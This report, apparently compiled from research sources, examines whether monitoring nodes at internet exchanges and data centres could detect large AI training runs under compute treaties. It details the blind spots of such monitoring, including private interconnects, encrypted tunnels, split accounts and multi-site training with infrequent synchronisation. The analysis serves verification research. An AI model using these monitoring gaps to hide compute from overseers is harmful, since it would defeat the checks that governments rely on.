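# Monitoring Large AI Training Runs from Internet Exchanges and Data Centres

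## What would a monitoring network for AI training be looking for?

A proposed monitoring network for AI training would use sensors and record checks to show when somebody is using a very large amount of computing to build an AI model, and who is acquiring the chips to do it. Nobody operates such a network today. The sensors, or nodes, would sit in data centres and at internet exchange points, the shared facilities where separate networks hand traffic to one another.

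The case for a monitoring network comes from arms control. Governments may some day agree to limit or license the training of the most powerful models, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unwilling to hold back unless they can trust their rivals to do the same. No such agreement exists yet. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway are leading a push for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 more countries have joined and the EU supports. The US government opposes international regulation of AI.

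### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters using batches of data. For each batch, the chips compute the model's predictions, work out how each parameter should change to make the predictions less wrong, and apply the changes. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the chips compute an answer to each request without changing the parameters.

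Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That implies about 16 trillion tokens of training data. One H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing, would need some 3,000 years to do the work at 40% of its top speed.

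Developers therefore spread a run over thousands of chips. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. After each step, the chips pool their results to keep the copies identical. Larger models do not fit on one chip, so developers also split the model across chips, which then have to exchange data even more often. A large training run thus involves long periods of synchronised computation, with heavy, regular traffic between neighbouring machines.

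The first difficulty for an outside observer is that finding a building full of AI chips does not show whether they are being used for training, because the same chips can do inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. Even the research half was probably not one giant run, since Epoch's earlier work found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, which proposes that public computing centres start publishing measurements now, treats the ability to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work as the first requirement for any verification scheme.

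### Data centres, exchanges and the parties on either side

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers with their power supply and cooling. Network engineers distinguish internal (east-west) traffic, which passes between machines inside the site, from outside (north-south) traffic, which passes between the site and the rest of the world. When all the chips are in one place, the results they pool during training are internal traffic. Answers to users' requests are outside traffic.

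An internet exchange point is a set of switches, often in a building where many networks rent space, that lets its members pass traffic directly to one another. According to the Internet Society, the largest content companies store and process their material in large data centres and connect to other networks at "points of presence" in rented facilities or at exchanges. A sensor at an exchange would therefore usually be some distance from the chips, and could register only traffic that had left the data centre and passed through the exchange. It would miss traffic sent over a private interconnect, which is a cable that two networks can run between them if they exchange a lot of data.

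Internet exchanges are of interest partly because some of their data is already public. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever, 2025) argues for using published exchange statistics to study how internet traffic grows and to detect outages around the world. Finding AI training in such figures is a much narrower problem than studying the internet in general.

Any such scheme involves an operator, who runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and a verifier, who checks those claims. Neither trusts the other. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the operator wants to protect confidential data, and the verifier wants assurance that nobody is evading the checks. A good node has to satisfy both, so it can't let the verifier read everything.

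### Why the rules count operations

Governments worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone build a weapon, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. The computing that goes into a model is easier to monitor, because a developer has to arrange it in advance and it runs on scarce, expensive hardware. Most proposals therefore use a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible.

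The EU's AI Act already sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. This duty can apply as early as the planning stage because large training runs involve "the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the guidelines as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The EU's 2026 amendment delayed many other duties but left these on their original timetable, according to the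 National Law Review.

The EU rule depends on providers reporting themselves, and outsiders have only a rough idea of who has exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP up to about mid-2025, and could not confidently rule out another 22. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch estimated training compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A sensor that measured computing directly would be valuable for this reason alone.

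Treaty proposals set limits on training runs ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of AI that surpasses humans. The agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²² upwards. It would forbid anyone to repeat some runs that companies have already carried out, such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets its limit at 10²⁵, and proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre set theirs at 10²⁷, with licensing from 10²⁵.

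Miotti and Aguirre also cap speed at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at full speed. An inspector can check a speed cap by counting chips in one visit, but checking a cap on total FLOP requires knowing what the chips did for weeks or months.

All these thresholds become outdated because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing. A fixed threshold therefore catches weaker and weaker models relative to the frontier, and a threshold meant to track danger has to be lowered. Writing for the news service MLex in April, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Baker and colleagues caution that even if a verifier can establish that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, somebody still has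 to show that the limit addresses the risk.

### What 10²⁵ FLOP looks like

Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% of peak, each chip performs 396 trillion operations per second. Ten thousand of them perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach 10²⁵ in 2.5 million seconds. The run would take 39 days at 30% of peak and about 23 days at 50%.

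Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are similar, at 1.9 gigawatts for some 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The example run would use around 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity over 29 days. The machines would fit in about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, with large cooling plant outside.

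The figures for the other thresholds use the same assumptions and scale in proportion. The training run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI lists, is included for comparison. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the power figures for the larger runs are somewhat high.

| Training compute | What it corresponds to | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Power for that many |
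|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 3 days | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 29 days | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4 | 4 years | 500,000 | 500 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Highest of the proposed treaty limits | 8 years | 1 million | 1 GW |

A network built to enforce the limit in the bottom row would be looking for something with the electricity demand of a city. For the top row, it would be looking for a load that Koopmanschap and Barten compare with those of large hospitals and hotels. That is well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellite searches start to become unreliable. A verifier who samples a large company's activity once a week could also miss a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, run at 40% of peak, could have completed one in about four hours.

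### Three tasks, and the nodes that serve them

Koopmanschap and Barten split the task of enforcing any compute limit into three problems, which shows what each type of node is useful for.

The first task is checking known sites. The biggest AI data centres can be located without sensors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world, and also examines Huawei's far smaller one in Inner Mongolia. Nodes on the premises would help check whether the chips are doing what the operator declared. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, or a fingerprint of it, without disturbing the flow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping all traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, and later requiring the operator to show that the declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. A power meter gives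 less detail, but also reveals less of the operator's business. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies whether power use can reveal training at a site that claims to be doing only inference.

Tracking new chips relies more on records than on sensors, and it is feasible because so few firms make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. A "node" for this purpose would be a reporting point at a factory, a customs office or a cloud provider. Cloud providers matter because the company that buys the chips is often not the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest.

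The remaining task is to find unknown sites. Taps and meters on the premises cannot help with this, because someone has to know where a site is before installing them. An exchange node is the only part of the proposed network that might detect an undeclared facility. It would be less useful at a known site, where a tap on the data centre's own cables would capture more. Existing proposals mostly rely on other means to find unknown sites. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance and only two include intercepting signals or network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover undeclared computing.

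The tasks depend on one another. If every new chip went straight into a monitored building, the search for hidden sites would only have to cover chips sold before the agreement began, and it would get easier as those chips aged. A failure in the search is harder to make up for, because without it the taps and meters would cover only the computing that operators choose to disclose. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to be the first of the three tasks to become unworkable as thresholds fall.

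### Where the idea comes from

The oldest precedent for monitoring AI training is the verification of weapons treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting unauthorised training or data centres and looks for precedents for each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, uses satellite images to evaluate states' reports of their nuclear activities and to plan its inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a regime modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, with routine audits, surprise inspections on request and cloud providers' usage logs tied to verified customers. The closest precedent for a standing network of sensors is the one used to detect nuclear tests.

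Hardware made the analogy plausible for AI. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023) observed that large training runs need so many specialised chips that they leave "a large physical and logistical footprint". The field of compute governance has developed around that observation. Its premise is that chips, unlike code or ideas, can be counted, but counting them is useful only as long as dangerous models need a lot of them.

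A third source of the idea is banking, where banks must report suspicious transactions and an authority combines the reports to find money launderers. Wasil and colleagues suggested doing the same with large purchases of AI hardware. Seferis and Fist extended the comparison to rented computing, where a customer might split a big job among several accounts, much as a launderer splits a deposit to stay under the reporting limit. The post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering) proposes the broadest version. It would combine company registers, procurement notices, import records, building permits, electricity and water data, job advertisements and satellite images into one map of who is preparing a large training run. The author calls the idea "very raw" and admits that the suggested data sources came from a chatbot, so it is best read as a rough sketch.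 Its "key nodes" are companies, sites and shipments tracked through public sources, rather than sensors.

Nobody appears to have published a design that puts monitoring nodes at internet exchanges. The closest engineering document, MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes gathering evidence with network taps on the computing clusters. The closest discussion of monitoring from outside is one paragraph in an appendix to Koopmanschap and Barten's paper. They write that a training cluster's distinctive traffic stays on its internal network, and that the traffic that gets out is modest, intermittent and at best a weak signal.

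## What can be seen of a training run at an internet exchange?

How much an exchange node could detect depends on what exchanges record and how much of the traffic to and from AI data centres passes through them.

### Ports, switches and records

An exchange's Ethernet switches pass data between the cables plugged into them. The two European exchanges discussed in *A Reproducibility Study of "IP Spoofing Detection in Inter-Domain Traffic"* (2019) each spread their switching equipment over several data centres. A member rents a port of fixed capacity, often 10, 100 or 400 gigabits per second (Gbps), and agrees with other members to hand over traffic directly, which engineers call peering. Both exchanges also run a route server, so that members don't have to negotiate with each of the others separately.

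Peering connects a network only to the other network and its customers. To reach the rest of the internet, a network buys transit, which means paying a larger network to carry its traffic. A data centre that downloads files from a storage company could therefore receive them by several routes. The files cross the exchange only if the two networks, or transit networks acting for them, peer there. A private interconnect bypasses the exchange's switches even when its cable runs through the same building.

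Three kinds of record are in common use at points where networks meet:

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Volume counter | Total traffic through a port or the whole exchange, usually every five minutes | Which machines are communicating, and why |
| Flow record | Bytes, packets, start and end times for the traffic between two endpoints | The content |
| Sampled packet | The addresses and other header fields of one packet in 10,000 or so, with a few bytes of content | Most packets, and any content that the sender encrypted |

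Exchanges often publish their volume counters as graphs. APNIC's *The IXP* (2024), an account of monitoring at the Namex exchange in Rome, shows traffic peaking at 784 Gbps one day. Concerts, football matches and the midnight toast at New Year show up in the Namex graphs. Flow records are more detailed, and *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points* (2016) used them to work out how full the links were between internet providers and neighbouring networks.

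Sampled packets are the most useful to a verifier. Data travels in packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, each with a header that network equipment uses to route it. Copying every packet is impractical, because a full copy of the traffic on the world's public exchanges would come to about 2 million terabytes a day. *Watching the IPv6 Takeoff from an IXP's Viewpoint* (2014) therefore sampled one packet in 16,000 and kept only the first 128 bytes of each. Keeping 128 bytes from one packet in 10,000 at every public exchange would produce about 28 terabytes a day, assuming an average packet of 1,000 bytes, and a single large organisation could store that much.

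According to *Lost in Space* (2014), which used similar samples from a large European exchange, 128 bytes are enough to hold the complete Ethernet, network and transport headers. The Ethernet header identifies the equipment of the two members that exchanged the packet. The network header gives the internet addresses of the sender and the recipient, and the transport header gives port numbers, which hint at the type of application.

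Encryption hides a packet's contents but leaves its addresses readable, because networks need them to deliver it. A node could therefore show how much data machines at a storage company sent to machines at an AI cloud on Tuesday night, but not whether the data was text for training, a film archive or a backup. If the two sides use an encrypted tunnel, the node would show only where the tunnel begins and ends.

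Exchanges may also leave out some of the information they could record. In the IPv6 study, software disguised every address consistently before storing the sample, so the researchers could tell when two packets came from the same machine or network, but not whose it was. A monitoring scheme could do the same and ask for identities only when a pattern looked suspicious.

### The view from public statistics

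The widest public survey of exchange traffic uses only volume counters. Kirci and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, checked the websites of all 1,065 exchanges in PeeringDB, a database in which networks list their own connections, and found continuous traffic figures for 472. Their software collected these figures throughout 2023 and 2024, reading them from images of graphs where an exchange published nothing more precise. The 472 exchanges have 87% of the world's exchange port capacity. Their combined daily average traffic rose from about 138 to 200 terabits per second (Tbps, or thousands of Gbps) over the two years, with peaks above 300 Tbps.

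Public traffic data is missing from some places that matter to anyone looking for AI training. Kirci and colleagues found no public feeds from China, and feeds for only 23% of India's exchanges. Only one of the ten exchanges registered in Fremont, California, publishes its traffic. *Peering market at a glance* (Luciani and Souter, 2026) counts 12 exchanges in China but advises "extreme caution" about the figures, because China has not opened its telecoms market in the way that usually allows exchanges to flourish.

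The published figures also exclude private interconnects, as 20 exchange operators confirmed to the ETH team. The researchers don't know what share of all internet traffic they observed, and they can't use their data to identify individual networks, separate one application from another or explain why traffic changed.

One finding by Kirci and colleagues might still help to identify automated traffic. At exchanges carrying less than about 1 Gbps, traffic varies erratically over the day. Above 10 to 15 Gbps, it follows a regular daily pattern set by human habits, with a trough before dawn and a peak in the evening. The team measured this regularity with Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness that is low when traffic has a clear daily rhythm and high when it is flat or irregular. Entropy generally fell as traffic grew, but it stayed high at a few busy exchanges. Several of these serve research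 and education, such as CERN's. The team suggests that automated transfers of scientific data, which can run at any hour, flatten the daily pattern there.

A verifier would face several problems in trying to find AI data centres the same way. The study did not inspect the traffic at the research exchanges, so the explanation is an educated guess. Those exchanges also stand out because machine traffic makes up so much of their total, whereas one AI site's traffic at a big commercial exchange would be too small to notice among the video streams. According to Luciani and Souter, the large European exchanges also have member networks from many countries, so there is no reason to expect their traffic to follow one country's daily cycle.

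AI traffic may not be flat. Backblaze's *Network Stats for Q2 2026* (2026) reports on the traffic of a cloud storage company that serves many AI customers. At one point in its network, traffic with "neoclouds", which are companies that rent out computing for AI, ran at 200 to 350 Gbps throughout May 2026, rising and falling with business hours. Traffic with the largest cloud companies was jagged, with outgoing data swinging between 50 and 150 Gbps. The figures cover only one company's customers and mix training with every other use of its storage, but they still show that a flat curve is neither necessary for AI traffic nor unique to it.

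### What leaves a single-site run

The heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building, so a single-site run needs its outside connections to bring in training data, download software updates, let engineers work remotely, and send out copies of the model. Most of this can happen before or after the run.

Downloading the text for a training run adds very little to internet traffic. The 16 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1-405B, at a little under four bytes each, come to about 60 terabytes. A data centre that downloaded them over a week would receive about 0.8 Gbps, as much as 160 households watching high-definition video at 5 Mbps. That is 0.0004% of the 200 Tbps that Kirci and colleagues measured worldwide. The daily average of that total typically fluctuates by 3.4 Tbps, more than 4,000 times the rate of the download.

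The download is also small compared with the traffic at a single exchange, which is a fairer comparison. The exchange in Frankfurt carries 12 Tbps on average, and the download would add less than 0.01%. At an exchange carrying only 150 Gbps, it would add about 0.5%, which ordinary daily variation could easily hide. A published volume graph is therefore no use for finding a text download.

Packet samples work much better. If an exchange samples one packet in *N*, a transfer of *B* bytes in packets of *s* bytes yields about *B* / (*s* × *N*) samples. For 60 terabytes in packets of 1,500 bytes, sampled at one in 10,000, that is 4 million samples. The error in the estimated volume is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of samples, or 0.05% here. Even five minutes of the week would yield about 2,000 samples, enough to estimate the speed of the transfer to within about 2%.

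The same calculations for other transfers show how much the type of data matters. The finished model in the table has 405 billion parameters at two bytes each. The 5-petabyte (5,000-terabyte) collection represents a dataset of images and video.

| Transfer | Size | Average speed if spread over a week | Time on one full 100 Gbps port | Samples at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 0.8 TB | 0.01 Gbps | About a minute | 54,000 |
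| Text dataset | 60 TB | 0.8 Gbps | 80 minutes | 4 million |
| Image and video dataset | 5,000 TB | 66 Gbps | 4.6 days | 330 million |

An exchange that carried any of these transfers would detect it, but it would be hard to tell what the transfer was. A hospital group backing up its scans, a broadcaster moving its archive and a developer fetching training data can all produce large encrypted transfers between a few machines. Speeds like those in the bottom row are also ordinary. In a one-hour sample that Backblaze published, one unnamed network was drawing about 73 Gbps from the company's storage in the eastern United States. At that speed, it would have received 5 petabytes within a week.

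Even if a verifier knew that a transfer was training text, its size would not reveal how much compute the run used, because that also depends on the number of parameters. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the limit in even the strictest of the proposed bans. Training Llama 3.1-405B on the same amount of text took almost four times the EU's threshold.

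The timing of traffic is not much more helpful. Developers keep and reuse datasets, so a run may start months after the last big transfer. Backblaze noticed a lull in its AI traffic during the winter of 2025–26. Help Net Security's *AI traffic is getting bigger, louder, and less predictable* gives two possible explanations from the company: business may slow down in winter, or customers may already have had their data and needed little more until the next update or training cycle. If the second is right, a data centre with a quiet connection could be idle or in the middle of a training run.

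Inference traffic differs from training traffic because a site that answers the public's questions exchanges data with many internet addresses all day. A large AI site with hardly any such traffic would be a more plausible training site than one with a lot. But a verifier could draw this conclusion only after accounting for all the site's connections, and an exchange covers just some of them.

### How much traffic bypasses the exchanges

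There seem to be no public figures for AI traffic alone, so the evidence on private interconnects comes from internet traffic in general. Most of it suggests that private links carry more traffic than the exchanges' shared switches. Namex, where Luciani and Souter work, and the London exchange LINX both arrange private interconnects for their members as well as public peering. Both exchanges know from their members that the private links carry "much, much" more traffic.

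In France, only 1.4% of the traffic exchanged with the four largest internet providers in 2024 went through exchanges in the country, according to France-IX (2026), an exchange operator citing the French telecoms regulator Arcep. Private interconnects and transit carried the rest. The figure describes traffic with household and business subscribers, so it does not transfer directly to AI data centres, but it shows how little of a country's traffic can be visible at its exchanges, even where the internet is busy. Arcep (2026) found that traffic into the main French providers had reached 56 Tbps by the end of 2025, and that five technology companies accounted for close to half of it.

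Google has gone furthest in leaving the shared switches. *Change in Google's peering policy* (Bhatia, 2025) explains that the company will not set up direct peering over an exchange with any new network. It prefers private 100 Gbps links with networks that take at least 10 Gbps from it at peak times, and sends smaller networks to approved intermediaries. Notes from Internet2 (2025), the network of American universities, attribute the change to Google's wish for more control after congestion further along the route affected its customers. Google did not cut off existing partners. According to its policy page, quoted in *Google is not turning up any new peering on IXs?* (NANOG, 2025), a mailing-list thread for network engineers, it keeps its connections to exchanges where it is already listed.

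In a comment published with Luciani and Souter's paper, the network engineer Philip Smith expects other large cloud companies to follow. He argues that they compete on service quality and so want connections they control from end to end. Kreitem (2026), in *The Peering Disconnect*, objects that this sort of selective peering weakens local exchanges and leaves whole countries more exposed to outages.

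Public peering probably still matters, since large companies are unlikely to keep paying for exchange ports they have no use for. Hernández, in *Public Peering Remains Important in the Hyperscale Era*, added up the port capacity of ten large content, cloud and network companies. Meta has 69 Tbps at 202 exchanges, Amazon has 51 Tbps, Microsoft has 39 Tbps and Google, despite its change of policy, has 30 Tbps. Luciani and Souter similarly note that far more networks use public peering than private interconnects, because running a cable to every partner would be impractical and too expensive.

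Port capacity is only an upper limit on traffic, however, and networks leave most of it unused as a reserve. The ETH team found that average traffic in North America was only about 5% of capacity. The location of the ports is more informative. In the exchange-by-exchange table that APNIC published with its version of Hernández's study, the ten companies have 22.8 Tbps of capacity at the main exchange in São Paulo and 5.7 Tbps at the Equinix exchange in Ashburn, Virginia. Google has 3 Tbps in São Paulo and 0.2 Tbps in Ashburn. Yet Ashburn lies in one of the densest clusters of data centres in the world, and Backblaze's traffic with AI clouds is concentrated there. Companies evidently buy exchange ports to reach audiences, and São Paulo has a very large one.

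Luciani and Souter recount that the first big US exchanges, in the 1990s, could not keep up with growing traffic, so engineers turned to private cables inside commercial data centres. The owners of those data centres earned far more from the cables than from exchanges. The United States now has more exchanges than any other country, but none is among the world's 25 largest by number of connected networks. Exchange nodes would therefore be weakest in a country that Backblaze estimates has 40% to 45% of the world's data centres.

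The largest transfers would be the easiest to notice at an exchange, but they are also the most likely to bypass it for ordinary commercial reasons, even when nobody is trying to hide them. Backblaze's engineers conclude that private interconnects suit large, bursty AI traffic best, because a separate physical path is easier to manage. *Network Stats for Q4 2025*, published by Backblaze, describes customers who move datasets of several petabytes and transfers that run at 100 Gbps to 1 Tbps. When customers first bring in very large collections, the company uses private fibre instead of the public internet to save money. A company that owns both the storage and the chips can avoid outside networks. For example, data moving between two Google sites can travel on Google's own long-distance fibre.

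Exchange operators would like to reverse the trend. DE-CIX (2025), which runs the Frankfurt exchange, has launched a service for AI companies and plans to extend it to training spread over several sites. The first phase connected more than 50 AI-related networks, including firms that rent out chips and firms that serve finished models, according to Peck in *World's first AI internet exchange launched by DE-CIX*. If such services catch on, exchanges will carry more AI traffic, though at first mainly from inference.

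### What exchange nodes could still do

The most realistic use for exchange nodes is mapping. Anyone can look up in PeeringDB which networks have ports at which exchanges and how large the ports are, and a new AI cloud that wants to reach customers has good reason to list itself. Observers can also track when ports are added. Kirci and colleagues followed two exchanges, in Switzerland and Rome, and recorded weekly additions of 10 to 300 Gbps. A little-known network that suddenly bought several large ports near a new industrial building would deserve a closer look.

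Packet samples would add detail to the map. Starting from the addresses of a known AI site, a verifier could list the networks that send it the most data, and then search for other networks that receive data from the same sources. *Lost in Space* combined samples from an exchange with three other sources of traffic data to work out which blocks of 256 internet addresses were in use. A verifier could use the same approach to notice when a block came into use. The samples would not give the block's location, because addresses belong to a network, which may have equipment in many places.

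Backblaze has devised a measure that could narrow the search, called "magnitude", which is the amount of traffic divided by the number of distinct addresses involved. Web hosting and household internet use have a low magnitude because their traffic is spread over many addresses. AI clouds have a high magnitude because a few machines exchange enormous amounts of data with the same partners for long periods. An exchange could compute magnitude from packet samples with disguised addresses, without revealing who its members' customers are. The measure would also pick out plenty of innocent traffic. Backblaze finds high magnitudes for general-purpose cloud companies as well as AI specialists, and transfers of scientific data or a large backup would look much the same.

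Nodes could also watch for sudden changes. In September 2023, average traffic at the Manama exchange in Bahrain fell from 300 to 150 Gbps. The drop was nearly 200 times as large as the text download in the example above. Kirci and colleagues spotted it easily in the public figures, but could only guess that a network had disconnected or a contract had ended. With packet samples, the exchange could have identified the member responsible within minutes.

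Most sudden changes in exchange traffic have nothing to do with AI. The ETH team found hundreds of unusual days in its data and is still checking them by hand. On 1 December 2024, the day after a major update to the video game Fortnite, Australian exchange traffic reached more than twice its normal level for a Sunday afternoon. A verifier would have to rule out game releases, football finals and cable faults before asking whether AI chips were involved. For most of these, the verifier would have to check the volume graph against the news.

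An exchange node could monitor a site only if the site's traffic passed through the exchange, and the verifier would often be unable to tell whether it did. Taps at the data centre, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid this uncertainty at known sites, because private cables and exchange traffic leave the same building. Exchange operators that arrange private interconnects could supply part of the missing information without measuring any traffic, because they know which members have ordered cables to one another. A verifier could learn from a list of these orders, for example, that an AI cloud had bought ten links to a storage company, even if no node detected traffic on them. The law of the country where an exchange operates determines whether it may share such a list or its packet samples.

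## Does training spread over several sites show up on the network?

When a training run spans several sites, some traffic that would otherwise stay inside one building travels between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool their chips over the internet. The companies can move enormous amounts of data over private fibre, while the communities are limited to ordinary internet connections. Neither kind of run is easy to detect from an exchange.

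### Why the sites have to exchange updates

Sites that train a model together must pool their results, as the chips within one data centre do. Mark Russinovich, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow link holds up the whole job, because the other chips sit idle until the transfer over that link finishes.

Chips in a single data centre update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Sites that each hold a full copy of the model need to exchange updates only once per batch, but that is still a lot of traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 batches. Sending all those updates at a typical home upload speed of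 60 Mbps would take 5,000 years.

Developers can also divide the model itself, but distance limits how finely they can do so. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the internet's main standards body, compares the delays each method tolerates. Splitting the calculations within a layer of the model works only if delays stay within tens of microseconds. Light in optical fibre covers only about 2 km in 10 microseconds, so the chips sharing a layer have to be close together. Sites that hold full copies of the model can tolerate delays of several hundred milliseconds, which is enough time for a signal to cross a continent and return.

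Larger models have larger updates. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has a 200 GB update, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending one every 10 seconds takes 160 Gbps in one direction, more than a 100 Gbps exchange port can carry.

### One company with several campuses

Microsoft has published a detailed account of such a network. In October 2025 it opened a data centre in Atlanta with the same "Fairwater" design as one in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a signal takes about 6 milliseconds to travel that far in fibre. Microsoft says it uses such distant sites because of land and electricity, and that the network supports work by OpenAI and others.

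Microsoft uses dedicated fibre, some new and some acquired years ago for other purposes. The network is separate from its general cloud traffic, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the speed of the connections between chips within a site (800 Gbps) but not the capacity of the link between the sites.

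According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI estimated what a much larger run would need by designing a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, with 10 gigawatts of power and 4,800 km of fibre. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using 100 times the computing that went into Grok 4. The sites would finish a batch about every five seconds and then have a quarter of a second to exchange updates. That would require 6,000 Tbps between neighbouring sites. Even averaged over the five seconds, each link would carry about 240 Tbps, more than the 200 Tbps that Kirci and colleagues measured at 472 internet exchanges combined. The fibre and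 switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

An exchange node would miss all of this traffic. Fressancourt and colleagues point out that training at one company's sites "does not need to touch the Internet", because private lines can connect them. A network tap where the fibre leaves the campus would capture the traffic. Fressancourt and colleagues also describe an on-off pattern in which a few large flows start at the same moment. Bursts of equal size between two AI campuses every few seconds would be hard to mistake for backups or customers' requests.

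However, the verifier would need taps on every cable and could install them only at known sites. The link also matters for counting compute, because two campuses that each stay below a FLOP limit may together exceed it, and a verifier who checks each separately would miss this.

A fibre link alone is weaker evidence. Building one across state lines requires permits that a verifier could look up, but Microsoft's reuse of old cables shows a company may not need to build much. Microsoft also says its network lets it move many kinds of AI work between sites, so a link does not prove that the sites are training one model.

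### Methods that synchronise rarely

Sites can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All sites start each round with the same parameters, θ. Each then trains alone for a number of batches, called inner steps, and site *m* ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ. The sites average the differences θ − θₘ and use the result to make one large update, called an outer step, to the shared model.

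The copies drift apart during each round, so the method is not equivalent to ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that the original experiments used up to 500 inner steps, which cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

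Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than the usual 32 bits. Each site stores the changes it left out and adds them to later updates.

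For the model with 100 billion parameters, the average speed needed to send one copy of the update is:

| Time between updates | Uncompressed (200 GB) | 4 bits per parameter (50 GB) | Compressed as in Covenant-72B (2.7 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 160 Gbps | 40 Gbps | 2.2 Gbps |
| 10 minutes | 2.7 Gbps | 0.67 Gbps | 0.04 Gbps |
| 1 hour | 0.44 Gbps | 0.11 Gbps | 0.006 Gbps |

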